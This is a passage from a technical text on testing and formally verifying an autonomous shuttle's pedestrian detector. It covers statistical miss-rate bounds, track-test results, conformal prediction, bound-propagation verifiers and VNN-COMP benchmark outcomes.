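Suppose the system misses a share p of encounters. The chance that it passes n independent ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 1 in 1,000, the system would get through 3,000 encounters only 5% of the time, so a clean run of 3,000 is good evidence that p is lower than that. In general, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so this limit is close to 3/n. For 1 in 10,000, the team needs

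n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956 encounters without a miss.

At one encounter per hour, a shuttle driving 5,000 hours a year would take six years to collect about 30,000 encounters, and ten shuttles would take about seven months.

The 95% confidence means that a shuttle exactly at the limit would pass this test only one time in 20, and a worse one less often. It isn't the probability that the shuttle meets its limit. A supplier who submitted 20 detectors exactly at the limit could expect one to pass.

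A good system can also fail the test. One that misses only 1 in 100,000 encounters has a 26% chance of at least one miss in 29,956. The team can reduce this risk by allowing one miss and testing more encounters. The required number of encounters, n, then solves (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05.

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Chance that a system ten times better than required passes |
|---|---|---|
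| 0 | 29,956 | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 97% |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for no misses, sees one and then extends the test to 47,400, a system exactly at the limit gets a second chance, which raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

Each sector around the vehicle also needs its own test. Testing four sectors at 1 in 10,000 and the bodywork sector at 1 in 100,000 takes about 419,000 encounters, 300,000 of them in the bodywork sector. Five separate claims at 95% confidence don't give 95% confidence in all five together, so the team could use 99% for each, which raises the number of encounters for each 1-in-10,000 sector from 29,956 to about 46,000.

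These numbers hold only if the encounters are independent and resemble the traffic on the route. Driving past the same dummy 30,000 times in one afternoon mostly repeats a single result. Engineers can use the same arithmetic when they add random noise to one image thousands of times, but the limit then applies only to that image.

### Why frames don't count separately

The frames of one encounter show the same person in the same coat under the same light, so a detector that fails on one frame will probably fail on the next. If a detector finds the pedestrian in all 30,000 frames of a test with 1,000 encounters and 30 frames each, that result therefore doesn't justify putting 30,000 into the formula and claiming a miss rate below 1 in 10,000.

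Statisticians describe this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the frames have nothing to do with each other and 1 if all frames of an encounter give the same result. With m frames per encounter, N frames are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.8 = 24.2, so the 30,000 frames are worth about 1,240. The upper limit on the miss rate per frame is then 0.24%, which is 24 times what the naive calculation gives. For the miss rate per encounter, the team has 1,000 results and a limit of 0.3%, or 30 times the requirement. Filming the same people at 60 frames a second would hardly change either figure.

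Multiplying per-frame miss rates gives an even worse error. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, the chance of missing that person in 30 independent frames is 0.1³⁰, or 10⁻³⁰. At one encounter per hour, the shuttle would overlook someone once in 10³⁰ hours, which is not credible for a camera. If the 10% consists of people whom the detector misses in every frame, the miss rate per encounter is also 10%. With a correlation of 0.8 between frames, the rate is about 4%, or one encounter in 23, under a common statistical model (the beta-binomial).

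Encounters can be correlated too. Suppose the team records 100 a day for 300 days, and encounters on the same day have a correlation of 0.05 because they share weather and light. The 30,000 encounters are then worth about 5,000 independent ones, and the limit rises to 6 in 10,000. The team can't estimate this correlation from a test without misses, because every result is the same. It has to use results from earlier versions that did miss people, or spread the recordings over more days and places.

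### Groups that an average hides

If the shuttle passes 30,000 independent encounters without a miss, the overall limit on its miss rate is 1 in 10,000, but the limit for any one group depends on how often that group appeared. The shares below are invented, though not implausible for a city route.

| Group | Encounters | Upper limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
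| People at night | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Children | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| People seen only at the image edge | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Children at night | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| Wheelchair users | 60 | 1 in 20 |

A detector that misses one wheelchair user in 50 would still have a 30% chance of finding all 60. To show from ordinary traffic that a detector misses only one wheelchair user in 10,000, the team would need about 15 million encounters, or 30 years of driving with 100 shuttles.

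Staging encounters with wheelchair users is much faster, but a few volunteers on one test track produce correlated results. The team could instead accept a weaker limit for rare groups. With a limit of one miss per 1,000 encounters, wheelchair users would add two misses per million encounters to the total, so the injury budget would barely change. But each wheelchair user would face ten times the risk of other pedestrians, and a safety case that reports only the total would hide that choice.

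Track tests of production cars have found such differences. In tests by the American motoring association AAA, reported in *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), cars avoided hitting a crossing adult dummy in 40% of runs at 20 mph. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) reports that cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in the 2019 tests and 60% in similar tests in 2025, with large differences between models. In daylight, high-visibility clothing sometimes helped and did no harm. At night, its effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, so it could make a road worker harder for some cars to detect.

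### The same test, different results

Hsu's *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* reports a more detailed set of track tests. NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, supervised the tests in 2020, which covered eleven 2020-model cars from ten manufacturers. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin with swinging arms. The mannequin crossed from the near side at 5 km/h, crossed from the far side at 8 km/h, stood in front of the car facing away, or walked away from it at 5 km/h. Testers repeated these scenarios in daylight, at night on low beam and at night on high beam, with no street lighting, bad weather or anything blocking the view. They recorded whether the car gave a collision warning, so the results don't show whether it would have braked in time.

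The table gives the number of warnings and the number of runs for six of the cars. Like Hsu's paper, it combines the two crossing scenarios into one group and the other two scenarios into another.

| Car | Day, crossing | Day, not crossing | Low beam, crossing | Low beam, not crossing | High beam, crossing | High beam, not crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0/6 | 6/6 | 0/7 | 4/7 | 0/6 | 5/6 |
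| 5 | 10/10 | 4/8 | 8/8 | 0/4 | 10/10 | 3/7 |
| 6 | 8/9 | 10/10 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 5/8 |
| 8 | 10/10 | 8/8 | 0/5 | 0/6 | 5/10 | 0/7 |
| 9 | 11/11 | 10/10 | 8/8 | 6/6 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| 11 | 10/10 | 6/6 | 3/6 | 4/7 | 8/8 | 12/12 |

Car 4 never warned of a crossing pedestrian in 19 runs but usually warned of one standing or walking ahead. Car 5 did roughly the opposite. Cars 6 and 8 warned in nearly every daytime run but in none of their 11 low-beam runs.

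Some cars were also inconsistent when nothing in the scenario changed. Car 11 on low beam warned in three of six runs across two crossing scenarios. Hsu lists an average warning time for both scenarios, so each produced at least one warning, and in at least one of them the car warned in some runs but not in others. The same reasoning applies to car 2 on low beam, and to car 5 in daylight when the mannequin wasn't crossing. A single successful run of a scenario is therefore weak evidence, even on a clear track with a mannequin that does the same thing every time.

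Counting warnings also hides how late they came. When the mannequin ran across from the far side, car 11 warned on average 1.29 seconds before the collision in daylight and 0.06 seconds before it on low beam. At 40 km/h, that is 14 m of warning against 0.7 m. (Hsu describes these values as times to collision, so a longer time should mean an earlier warning, although the paper's conclusions treat it as slower detection.)

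Hsu used Fisher's exact test to check whether each car responded the same way to crossing and non-crossing pedestrians. Cars 6 and 8 on low beam got the most reassuring p-value possible because they responded to neither. The test measures only consistency, so a team that reported its result alone would make these two cars look good.

Car 9 warned in all 55 of its runs. By the formula for runs without a miss, this supports a miss rate below about 5% in these scenarios, but only if the runs were independent, and repeated runs with the same mannequin hardly are. The tests also used only an adult mannequin on foot, although seven of the eleven owner's manuals list small or short pedestrians as a limitation and one lists wheelchair users.

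### The mileage argument

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated how many miles automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They first applied the formula for clean runs to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Showing that the cars' death rate was 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of the test succeeding if this was true, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't demonstrate safety through test driving alone.

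For deaths, the arithmetic still holds, but the time the testing takes depends on the size of the fleet. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million automated miles. The argument was also weaker for more common events, because 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would have been enough to show that the cars matched the human rate. However, the calculation assumes that the car doesn't change during the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only for the software version tested, and few developers would freeze their software for 12 years.

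The shuttle's requirement already shortens the test because it limits missed pedestrians rather than injuries. To show directly that misses cause no more than one serious injury per million hours, the operator would need three million hours without such an injury. Counting misses reduces this to about 30,000 hours, under the budget's assumption that only one miss in 100 injures someone. If one in ten does, the test takes ten times as long.

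### Three ways to need fewer miles

**Scenario-based testing** replaces most ordinary driving with situations chosen in advance. The team estimates the miss rate in each scenario, multiplies it by the scenario's share of real encounters, and adds up the results. This avoids much uneventful driving, but it assumes that the list of scenarios is complete and the shares are right. Suppose the list leaves out 1% of real encounters. If the detector misses one in 100 of those, its overall miss rate reaches the allowed 1 in 10,000 even if it never misses anyone in a listed scenario. The team therefore still needs some random driving to find out how often the shuttle meets something that isn't on the list.

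**Importance sampling** deliberately makes difficult encounters more common in a simulator and then corrects for it. Each miss counts in proportion to

weight = frequency in real traffic / frequency in the test.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a child on a rainy night, and the simulator includes one in half of its 20,000 tests. If the detector misses 500 of these 10,000 children, each miss has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. These misses add an estimated 500 × 0.002 / 20,000, or 5 in 100,000, to the overall miss rate, which is half the allowance. The team would need about ten million ordinary encounters to see 500 such misses.

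The weights are only as accurate as the traffic data used to set them. If rainy-night encounters with children actually make up one in 200 encounters, their contribution is 2.5 in 10,000 and the shuttle fails. The simulator also has to reproduce the detector's real failures. In the comparison of rebuilt encounters, simulator A did so and simulator B did not.

Even if the detector passes all 10,000 ordinary encounters in the other half of the test, the upper limit on its failure rate for those encounters is still 3 in 10,000, three times the whole allowance. Importance sampling reduces the testing needed only if the team already knows where the failures are, and it can't show that an unexamined region is safe.

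**Prior evidence** is what the team knows before road testing begins. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) respond to Kalra and Paddock with a Bayesian method, which starts from a degree of belief and updates it with the test results. A full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible miss rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Their method requires less, for example 80% confidence that the system has met an engineering goal, plus the lowest miss rate any system could achieve. It then uses the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits these statements.

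Applied to the shuttle, with a goal of 1 in 100,000 and a required limit of 1 in 10,000, the confidence after n encounters without a miss is at least

θ(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [θ(1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ],

where θ is the confidence before the test. With θ = 80%, the team reaches 95% after about 17,300 clean encounters instead of 29,956. With θ = 90% it needs about 8,300, and with θ = 50% about 32,700, slightly more than without the method. (The two kinds of 95% mean different things, so the comparison is only a rough one.)

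A single miss adds a lot of testing under this method. If the best conceivable rate is 1 in 100 million and the prior confidence is 80%, one miss raises the requirement to about 108,000 encounters, more than twice the 47,400 from the ordinary calculation. On a pessimistic reading, the miss suggests that the system hasn't met its goal, because a system that had met it would almost never miss anyone.

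The result then depends on whether the 80% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on how often similar systems with similar evidence turned out to be sound. They expect the strongest prior evidence to come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A radar that stops the shuttle when something is directly in front of it might qualify, but 80% would be hard to defend for a newly trained fisheye detector. Like Kalra and Paddock's method, this one assumes a constant failure rate and independent miles, so both are less reliable when encounters are correlated.

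### Safety margins around boxes

The tests so far check whether the system finds a person. The system also has to locate that person correctly, and conformal prediction uses the detector's past errors to set a margin around the predicted location. The team measures the detector's error on each of n labelled examples that were not used in training, called the calibration set. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin for every later prediction, where α is the share of failures the team will tolerate.

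Suppose the detector places the bottom edge of nine pedestrians' boxes with errors of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0 pixels. For 90% coverage, the margin is the error at position 10 × 0.9 = 9 in this list, which is 3.0 pixels. If a tenth pedestrian comes from the same conditions, their error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the largest and at least a 90% chance of lying within the margin. This works even for a bad detector, which gets a wide margin. At 17.7 m, three pixels correspond to roughly 2.4 m on the road, so this margin would be valid but too wide for the shuttle's 1 m allowance.

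The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With nine examples, there is a one in 20 chance that the true coverage is below 72% (the ninth root of 0.05, from the same formula as the clean run). Larger sets reduce this uncertainty. For 99.99% coverage, the team needs at least 9,999 examples to have an error at the required position when errors are ranked by size, and 30 frames of one pedestrian don't count as 30 examples.

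The margins around a predicted box must hold for all four edges at once. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) adds up the failure rates allowed for each edge, so allowing 10% per edge guarantees that all four margins hold for at least 60% of boxes. On three driving datasets, this coverage was 69% to 75%. Making the margins wider where the detector was less certain raised the average IoU between the enlarged and true boxes from 75% to 80% on one dataset, while coverage fell from 75% to 72%, still above the guarantee.

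Adding margins to bounding boxes does not help with people the detector misses, because they have no box. Timans, Straehle and colleagues (2024) state in *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* that their guarantee covers only detected objects. In *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023), margins raised the share of detected signals that lay entirely inside their boxes from 11% to 92%, but did not recover the signals the detector had missed. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and the enlarged boxes fully contain 90% of those, only 72% of all pedestrians are fully inside a box.

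*Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) therefore also calibrates the confidence threshold. It lowers the threshold until the average loss on the calibration set, plus a small correction for the set's size, is within a chosen limit. If that loss is the share of objects missed, the guarantee covers misses too. Lowering the threshold can't help with a person for whom the detector produces no box at any threshold.

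The guarantees also require new images to come from the same conditions as the calibration set. Even then, they apply only to average coverage, which can hide poor coverage at night. The guarantee on the average no longer holds when the mix of conditions changes, for example because the shuttle starts to run in the evening. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows coverage falling below the promised level when only the frequency of each class in the test set changes. Ries and colleagues tested a detector on a dataset it wasn't trained on, but they calibrated the margins on that same dataset, so their results don't show what happens when conditions change after calibration.

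Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) tested such a change in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a preliminary study with ordinary cameras. A threshold set on clear days to miss at most 20% of objects missed 28% to 36% at night. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions brought the rate back within 20% but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The shuttle's limit per encounter is 2,000 times stricter than 20% per image. Tracking across frames helps with both kinds of error, but no planner could drive using a list with 100 false objects in it. Lowering the threshold can't make up for a detector that picks up too little at night, so the operator would have to improve the cameras or the lighting, or stop the service at dusk.

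## Proving bounds on the detector's output

The shuttle's camera records 1,221 colour values for a pedestrian 17.7 m away. If each value may rise by one brightness level, fall by one or stay the same, there are about 10⁵⁸² different images, far too many to test. Formal verification can cover them all at once by using the network's weights to calculate limits that the output can't exceed for any of these images. If even the worst output within those limits is acceptable, the detector finds the pedestrian in every image.

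The team has to prove that for every image in the perturbation set, the detector outputs at least one box that meets three conditions:

- class = pedestrian
- confidence ≥ c
- IoU with the true box ≥ t

The value of c is the confidence threshold the shuttle uses, and the team chooses t, for example 0.5. A verifier is software that attempts the proof by searching for a counterexample, which here is an image in the set for which every box fails at least one condition. It finds one, shows that none exists, or stops without an answer.

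A detector produces hundreds of candidate boxes, and a small change in the image can make a neighbouring candidate the best one. The simplest approach is to prove that one particular candidate meets all three conditions throughout the set. This is stricter than the requirement, so the proof can fail even if the detector always finds the person.

### Bound propagation by hand

Most verifiers rely on bound propagation, which starts with a range for each input and calculates the resulting ranges layer by layer. A typical network alternates weighted sums with a simple function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a tiny network with two inputs:

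y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

where x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose y must stay above −0.3.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest method, keeps only the lowest and highest values at each step. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ lie between 0.8 and 1.2, and ReLU doesn't change them because they are positive. Subtracting one range from the other puts y between 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The lower limit is below −0.3, so the proof fails.

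But y can never reach −0.4. The first term is 0.8 only if x₁ is 0.9, and the second is 1.2 only if x₁ is 1.1. A better method keeps the formulas as well as the ranges. Since both sums are positive,

y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) = −2x₂,

which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. This range is exact and proves that y stays above −0.3.

In this example, interval arithmetic made the range twice as wide as necessary. If each of ten layers did that, the final range would be about a thousand times too wide.

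Keeping the formulas is harder when a ReLU's input can be negative or positive. Suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 0.2 instead. Both sums then lie between −0.1 and 0.3, and neither ReLU is a straight line over that range. CROWN, a widely used verification method, encloses each such ReLU between two lines. For an input z between −0.1 and 0.3, suitable lines are

0.75z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75(z + 0.1).

Using the lower line for the first term and the upper line for the second gives y ≥ −1.5x₂ − 0.075, so y is at least −0.225. This bound is 0.025 below the true minimum of −0.2. A bound computed this way can never be above the true minimum, so any proof based on it is valid.

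This looseness builds up with depth. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) verified small networks that steer a simulated car. With the same number of neurons, deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with wider layers. A team that wants to verify its detector therefore has to consider depth when it designs the network.

### Splitting the problem

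In the second example, a requirement that y stay above −0.21 would hold, but the bound of −0.225 is too loose to prove it. Branch and bound splits the inputs into smaller ranges and bounds y on each. If x₁ is between 0.1 and 0.2, neither sum is negative, so y = −2x₂, which is at least −0.2. If x₁ is between 0 and 0.1, each sum's range shrinks to −0.1 to 0.2, and tighter lines with a slope of two thirds also give a lower bound of −0.2. The two ranges cover every input, so the requirement holds.

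Splitting the input ranges works well with one or two inputs. With thousands of pixels, halving each range would produce far too many parts to check, so verifiers often split on individual ReLUs instead. They treat a ReLU's input as negative in one case and positive in the other, which makes the ReLU a straight line in each. Splitting on thirty ReLUs can still produce about a billion cases, so a verifier is practical only if it can settle most of them in large groups.

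A verifier is sound if it never claims to have proved a false statement, and complete if it can prove every true statement given enough time. CROWN without splitting is sound but incomplete. Branch and bound can make it complete for ReLU networks, but may take impractically long. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an attempt to prove or disprove 60,000 statements about six image classifiers trained specifically to be verifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per statement, 5% remained undecided overall, and 14% for the worst network.

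Soundness matters more than completeness for safety, because an unsound verifier may approve a detector that misses people. An incomplete verifier may reject a good detector, which wastes the team's time.

### From box edges to IoU

Bound propagation gives a range for each edge of a box, but the requirement is about IoU. Calculating IoU involves multiplying widths by heights and dividing one area by another, whereas verifiers are built mainly for linear conditions. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) solves this in two steps. An existing verifier first calculates the range of each edge. The paper's method, IBP IoU (also known as VerifIoU), then finds the lowest IoU that any box within those ranges could have.

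The second step is quick because moving an edge towards its true position never lowers the IoU, wherever the other three edges are. The worst box therefore has every edge at one end of its range, which leaves only 16 combinations to check. If the left edge could pass the right edge, the box may collapse, and the lower limit on the IoU is zero.

Suppose the detector draws a perfect box around a pedestrian, and the verifier shows that each edge may move by up to 2 pixels in either direction. In the worst case, all four edges move inwards, and the IoU for a box of 15 by 50 pixels falls to (11 × 46) / (15 × 50) = 0.67.

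| Pedestrian's distance | Box, pixels | Worst-case IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 13 m | 15 × 50 | 0.67 |
| 17.7 m | 11 × 37 | 0.57 |
| 30 m | 6 × 22 | 0.27 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the same movement is acceptable at 17.7 m but not at 30 m, where the threshold allows each edge to move by only about one pixel. Any initial error reduces the margin further. If the box at 13 m starts 2 pixels too far to the right, its worst-case IoU falls from 0.67 to 0.54.

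Applying interval arithmetic to the IoU formula would give a much looser limit. For the box at 13 m, the overlap lies between 506 and 750 pixels and the predicted area between 506 and 1,026. Combining the worst values gives 506 / (750 + 1,026 − 506) = 0.40, which would fail the threshold. No box can have both an area of 1,026 pixels and an overlap of only 506, but interval arithmetic allows this combination because, as in the small network, it treats related quantities as independent.

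Even the exact method treats the four edges as independent. If a change in the image can only move the whole box by 2 pixels horizontally and vertically, the worst-case IoU is 0.71 at 13 m and 0.43 at 30 m, compared with 0.67 and 0.27 when the edges move independently. The limits in the table are exact for the ranges given, but may be pessimistic for the network.

Checking related outputs together can prove a requirement for many more images than checking each output separately. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, verified a network that locates 23 points on a parked aircraft, from which other software calculates the aircraft's position. An earlier method checked each point separately and proved the requirement for 47.5% of images. Checking all points against one joint tolerance raised this to 99.5%. With half the tolerance, the earlier method proved the requirement for no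 images, while the joint method still proved it for 99%.

Cohen and colleagues tested their IoU bounds on handwritten digits and on runways seen from an approaching aircraft. The runway test used 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport in clear weather, taken 0.33 to 1.08 nautical miles from the runway and reduced to 256 by 256 pixels. The runway boxes covered 70 to 706 pixels, a range that includes the shuttle's pedestrian at 17.7 m, who covers about 407.

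They measured the share of images for which the IoU provably stayed at or above 0.5 under noise, brightness or contrast changes, and reported that the exact bounds outperformed interval arithmetic. This supports the method for calculating IoU, but the task was much easier than the shuttle's. Each image contained one runway, and the small network output only four box coordinates, with no confidence score or competing boxes. The strongest noise was 0.002, or about half a brightness level if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

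An IoU guarantee does not ensure that the detector meets the position requirement. At 17.7 m, moving every edge of the box by 2 pixels still meets the IoU threshold, but the movement of the bottom edge shifts the estimated position by more than the 1 m allowed. The team should therefore set a separate limit for the bottom edge. This limit is also easier to verify because it applies directly to one network output rather than to IoU.

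### Removing duplicate boxes

Most detectors produce several overlapping boxes for each person. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a set threshold, and repeats this with the boxes that remain.

A property proved for the network's raw output may not hold after non-maximum suppression. Suppose a child stands directly in front of an adult 13 m from the shuttle. The adult's box measures 15 by 50 pixels, and the child's measures 12 by 30 and lies entirely inside it. Their IoU is 360/750 = 0.48, so with a suppression limit of 0.5, both boxes remain. If the top and side edges of the adult's box each move inwards by one pixel, the IoU rises to 360/637 = 0.57. If the adult's box has the higher confidence, the software then deletes the child's box, and the planner never receives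 it.

Suppression is hard to verify because small changes in confidence can reverse its decisions. If one box has a confidence between 0.75 and 0.85 and another between 0.73 and 0.83, either could rank higher. Ten boxes with overlapping confidence ranges can have up to 3.6 million orders, and the order matters because a box that has been deleted can no longer remove others. Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the same candidate always has the highest confidence. That assumption is reasonable with one runway in view, but not on a street with several pedestrians.

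A simpler condition is sufficient. The child's box is safe from suppression if its lowest possible confidence is higher than the highest possible confidence of every box that might overlap it too much. This check needs only the ranges the verifier has already calculated, but it will often fail for people standing close together. Those cases need a more detailed analysis or a different way of removing duplicates. Some detectors learn to output one box per object and so don't need suppression, but the team must then verify duplicate removal as part of the network.

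### What current tools can prove

VNN-COMP, the annual competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, runs verifiers on the same problems, on hardware of equal cost. Thirteen tools took part in 2026. Tools gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each incorrect one. The organisers then scaled the results so that the best tool on each of the main track's 24 benchmarks received 100 points.

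One benchmark tests an object detector, a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller network inside. The detector divides a colour image of only 52 by 52 pixels into 13 by 13 cells and predicts five boxes for each cell, 845 in total. At least one box must still predict the object with enough confidence after any change to the image within a small limit. The benchmark specifies no minimum IoU, and the requirement applies before non-maximum suppression.

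The table shows the four highest-scoring tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that searches for counterexamples and uses bound propagation without branching.

| Tool | Main-track score | Results counted as incorrect | YOLO statements proved, of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1 | 66 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 0 | 64 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 0 | 50 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 94 | 64 |
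| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 14 | 8 |

None of the other eight tools solved any YOLO problem. The difference between 8 and 66 proofs suggests that bound propagation alone isn't enough even for a small detector, although the leading tools have other advantages. No tool found a counterexample, so the six statements that α,β-CROWN did not prove may be true or false.

The result is encouraging, but the detector's designers had made it easier to verify by keeping it small and training it on deliberately altered images. In another benchmark, with networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved any of the 45 statements, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36. The comparison isn't direct, because those networks use a binary arithmetic that many verifiers handle poorly. Still, the benchmark shows that success on one small vision network doesn't guarantee success on another.

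The YOLO benchmark's image has 52 × 52 × 3 = 8,112 input values. A colour image of 1,280 by 960 pixels has 3,686,400, or 454 times as many, and the shuttle has four cameras. Shrinking the shuttle's image to 52 pixels wide wouldn't work, because a pedestrian 13 m away would be less than one pixel wide and two pixels tall.

The difficulty of a proof depends on more than the number of inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 statements about a large image classifier with about 150,000 inputs, though some of the statements allowed only one pixel to change and others allowed every pixel to change. The organisers list a Collins Aerospace benchmark with 1.2 million inputs, about as many as in a 640 by 640 colour image. Four tools found counterexamples to all six of its statements, so tools can already show that a network of this size fails, even where they can't prove that it works.

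A 52-by-52-pixel crop of the shuttle's full-resolution image would be just large enough to contain the pedestrian at 13 m. The team could therefore try to verify a small second network that checks such crops for people. Covering the whole image would take more than 450 crops even without overlap, and many more with enough overlap to avoid cutting people in half. Checking only the area directly in front of the shuttle might be feasible.

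Each proof also applies only to changes around one image. The YOLO benchmark allows five minutes per statement on average. Checking one image from each of 30,000 encounters at that rate would take up to 104 days on one machine. Even then, the proofs would not cover a pedestrian in a different pose or coat. The percentage of test images with a proof is a sample estimate, and the team still needs the statistical bounds to say how often the detector misses people on the route.

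Training a network to be verifiable can make it worse at its main task. Ladner and colleagues report results for classifiers that sort very small photographs into ten classes. One network, when trained to resist changes of 2 brightness levels out of 255, classified 84% of images correctly and provably kept the right answer for 66%. When it was trained to resist changes of 8 levels, these figures fell to 57% and 35%. A detector that gained robustness to tiny changes but missed many more people in ordinary images would make the shuttle less safe.

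**Errors in the verifiers.** A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. The competition counted 955 results from Agate, an early version of a new tool, as incorrect. Its developer partly attributes these to a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The competition's count combines false proofs with missing and invalid counterexamples, so it doesn't show how often a tool reported an unsafe network as safe. For the shuttle, false proofs are much worse than the other errors. An invalid counterexample is easy to detect by running the image through the network.

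False proofs are hard to detect because the right answer is usually unknown. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image network, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 statements, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The organisers gave ACT no penalty, but the benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT's result could therefore be a real advance or an error.

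Other benchmarks include problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples, and a team should run its chosen verifier on these before using it. It should also repeat important proofs with a second, independently developed tool. A better long-term solution, named by Ladner and colleagues, is to require verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check. Vibecheck makes this more pressing because its developers built it in two months, largely with an AI coding assistant. It came second without a recorded error, but an assessor can't rely on code merely because it performed well in a competition.

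Number formats are another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. PyRAT accounts for this rounding when it runs on a CPU. As with testing, the team has to verify the quantised network that goes into the vehicle, or prove a limit on how far its output can differ from the original network's.

### Small pixel changes and real weather

Most verification research allows every pixel to change independently by a small amount. This is useful against sensor noise and some attacks, but fog and darkness change an image far more. Enlarging the permitted change to include them would make the requirement impossible to meet.

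Suppose a plain grey pedestrian has a brightness of 60 against a background of 100. At 17.7 m, fog with 100 m visibility and a brightness of 200 changes these values to about 118 and 141. The pedestrian is 58 levels brighter but still differs from the background by 23 levels. If every pixel may change independently, however, a change of 20 levels can make both values 80, and the pedestrian disappears. A set of images large enough to include the fog therefore also includes images with no visible pedestrian, so no detector could pass. Ghalan and colleagues make the same objection for night images.

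A semantic perturbation set avoids this by allowing only changes that follow a stated pattern. In a brightness set, for example, all pixel values rise or fall together, so the verifier handles one unknown number instead of thousands. DeepCert (see the section on the safety case) applies this idea to haze, blur and contrast.

### Fog and darkness on a simulated road

Ghalan and colleagues built such sets from pairs of simulated images. From the same camera position, they rendered a clear view and a view in fog, at night or with low sun, then blended the two:

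image(s) = clear image + s × (degraded image − clear image), with s from 0 to 1.

They divided the range of s into 16 parts and used CROWN to calculate how far the steering could move in each. The networks compute steering directly from camera images, without detecting objects, and have only 5,152 to 101,888 ReLUs. The results therefore show that bounds can be calculated over this kind of set, but not that this can be done for the shuttle's detector.

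The car drove at 20 mph, slightly faster than the shuttle, and had 0.67 m of free space on each side of its lane. If a steering error Δδ lasts for a time T, a car with speed v and wheelbase L drifts sideways by about

y = v²T²Δδ / (2L).

With T = 1.85 s, a constant steering error of only 0.84 degrees would use up the car's 0.67 m margin. Ghalan and colleagues chose T from the highway tests and kept it for a second road, an urban arterial. They counted a network as verified if the average steering change along the route stayed below this limit, even when s could differ at every position.

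They tested two networks on each road, one trained only in clear conditions and one trained in all four. Excluding the clear-weather cases, where there was no change to verify, this gave 12 comparisons between the calculation and simulated driving. The results agreed in ten, and the car never left its lane in a case that passed verification. In the other two, the car stayed in its lane but verification failed, because the calculation allowed the fog or darkness to vary along the road in the most harmful way.

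That is a good result for a calculation that takes minutes, but one verified case had no margin at the reported precision. The network trained in all conditions drifted 2.19 feet in low sun, which is the whole allowance. The calculation limits only the steering change the sun adds, not the error the network already makes in clear weather. A similar proof for a detector would have to include its initial box error.

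The calculation also showed that the steering change isn't always largest when a weather or lighting condition is at full strength. For the arterial network trained only in clear weather, the steering change was 0.69 times the limit in full-strength fog but 1.01 times the limit in fog at 41% strength. For low sun, it was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times at 60%. Testing only at full strength could therefore miss a failure at a lower strength.

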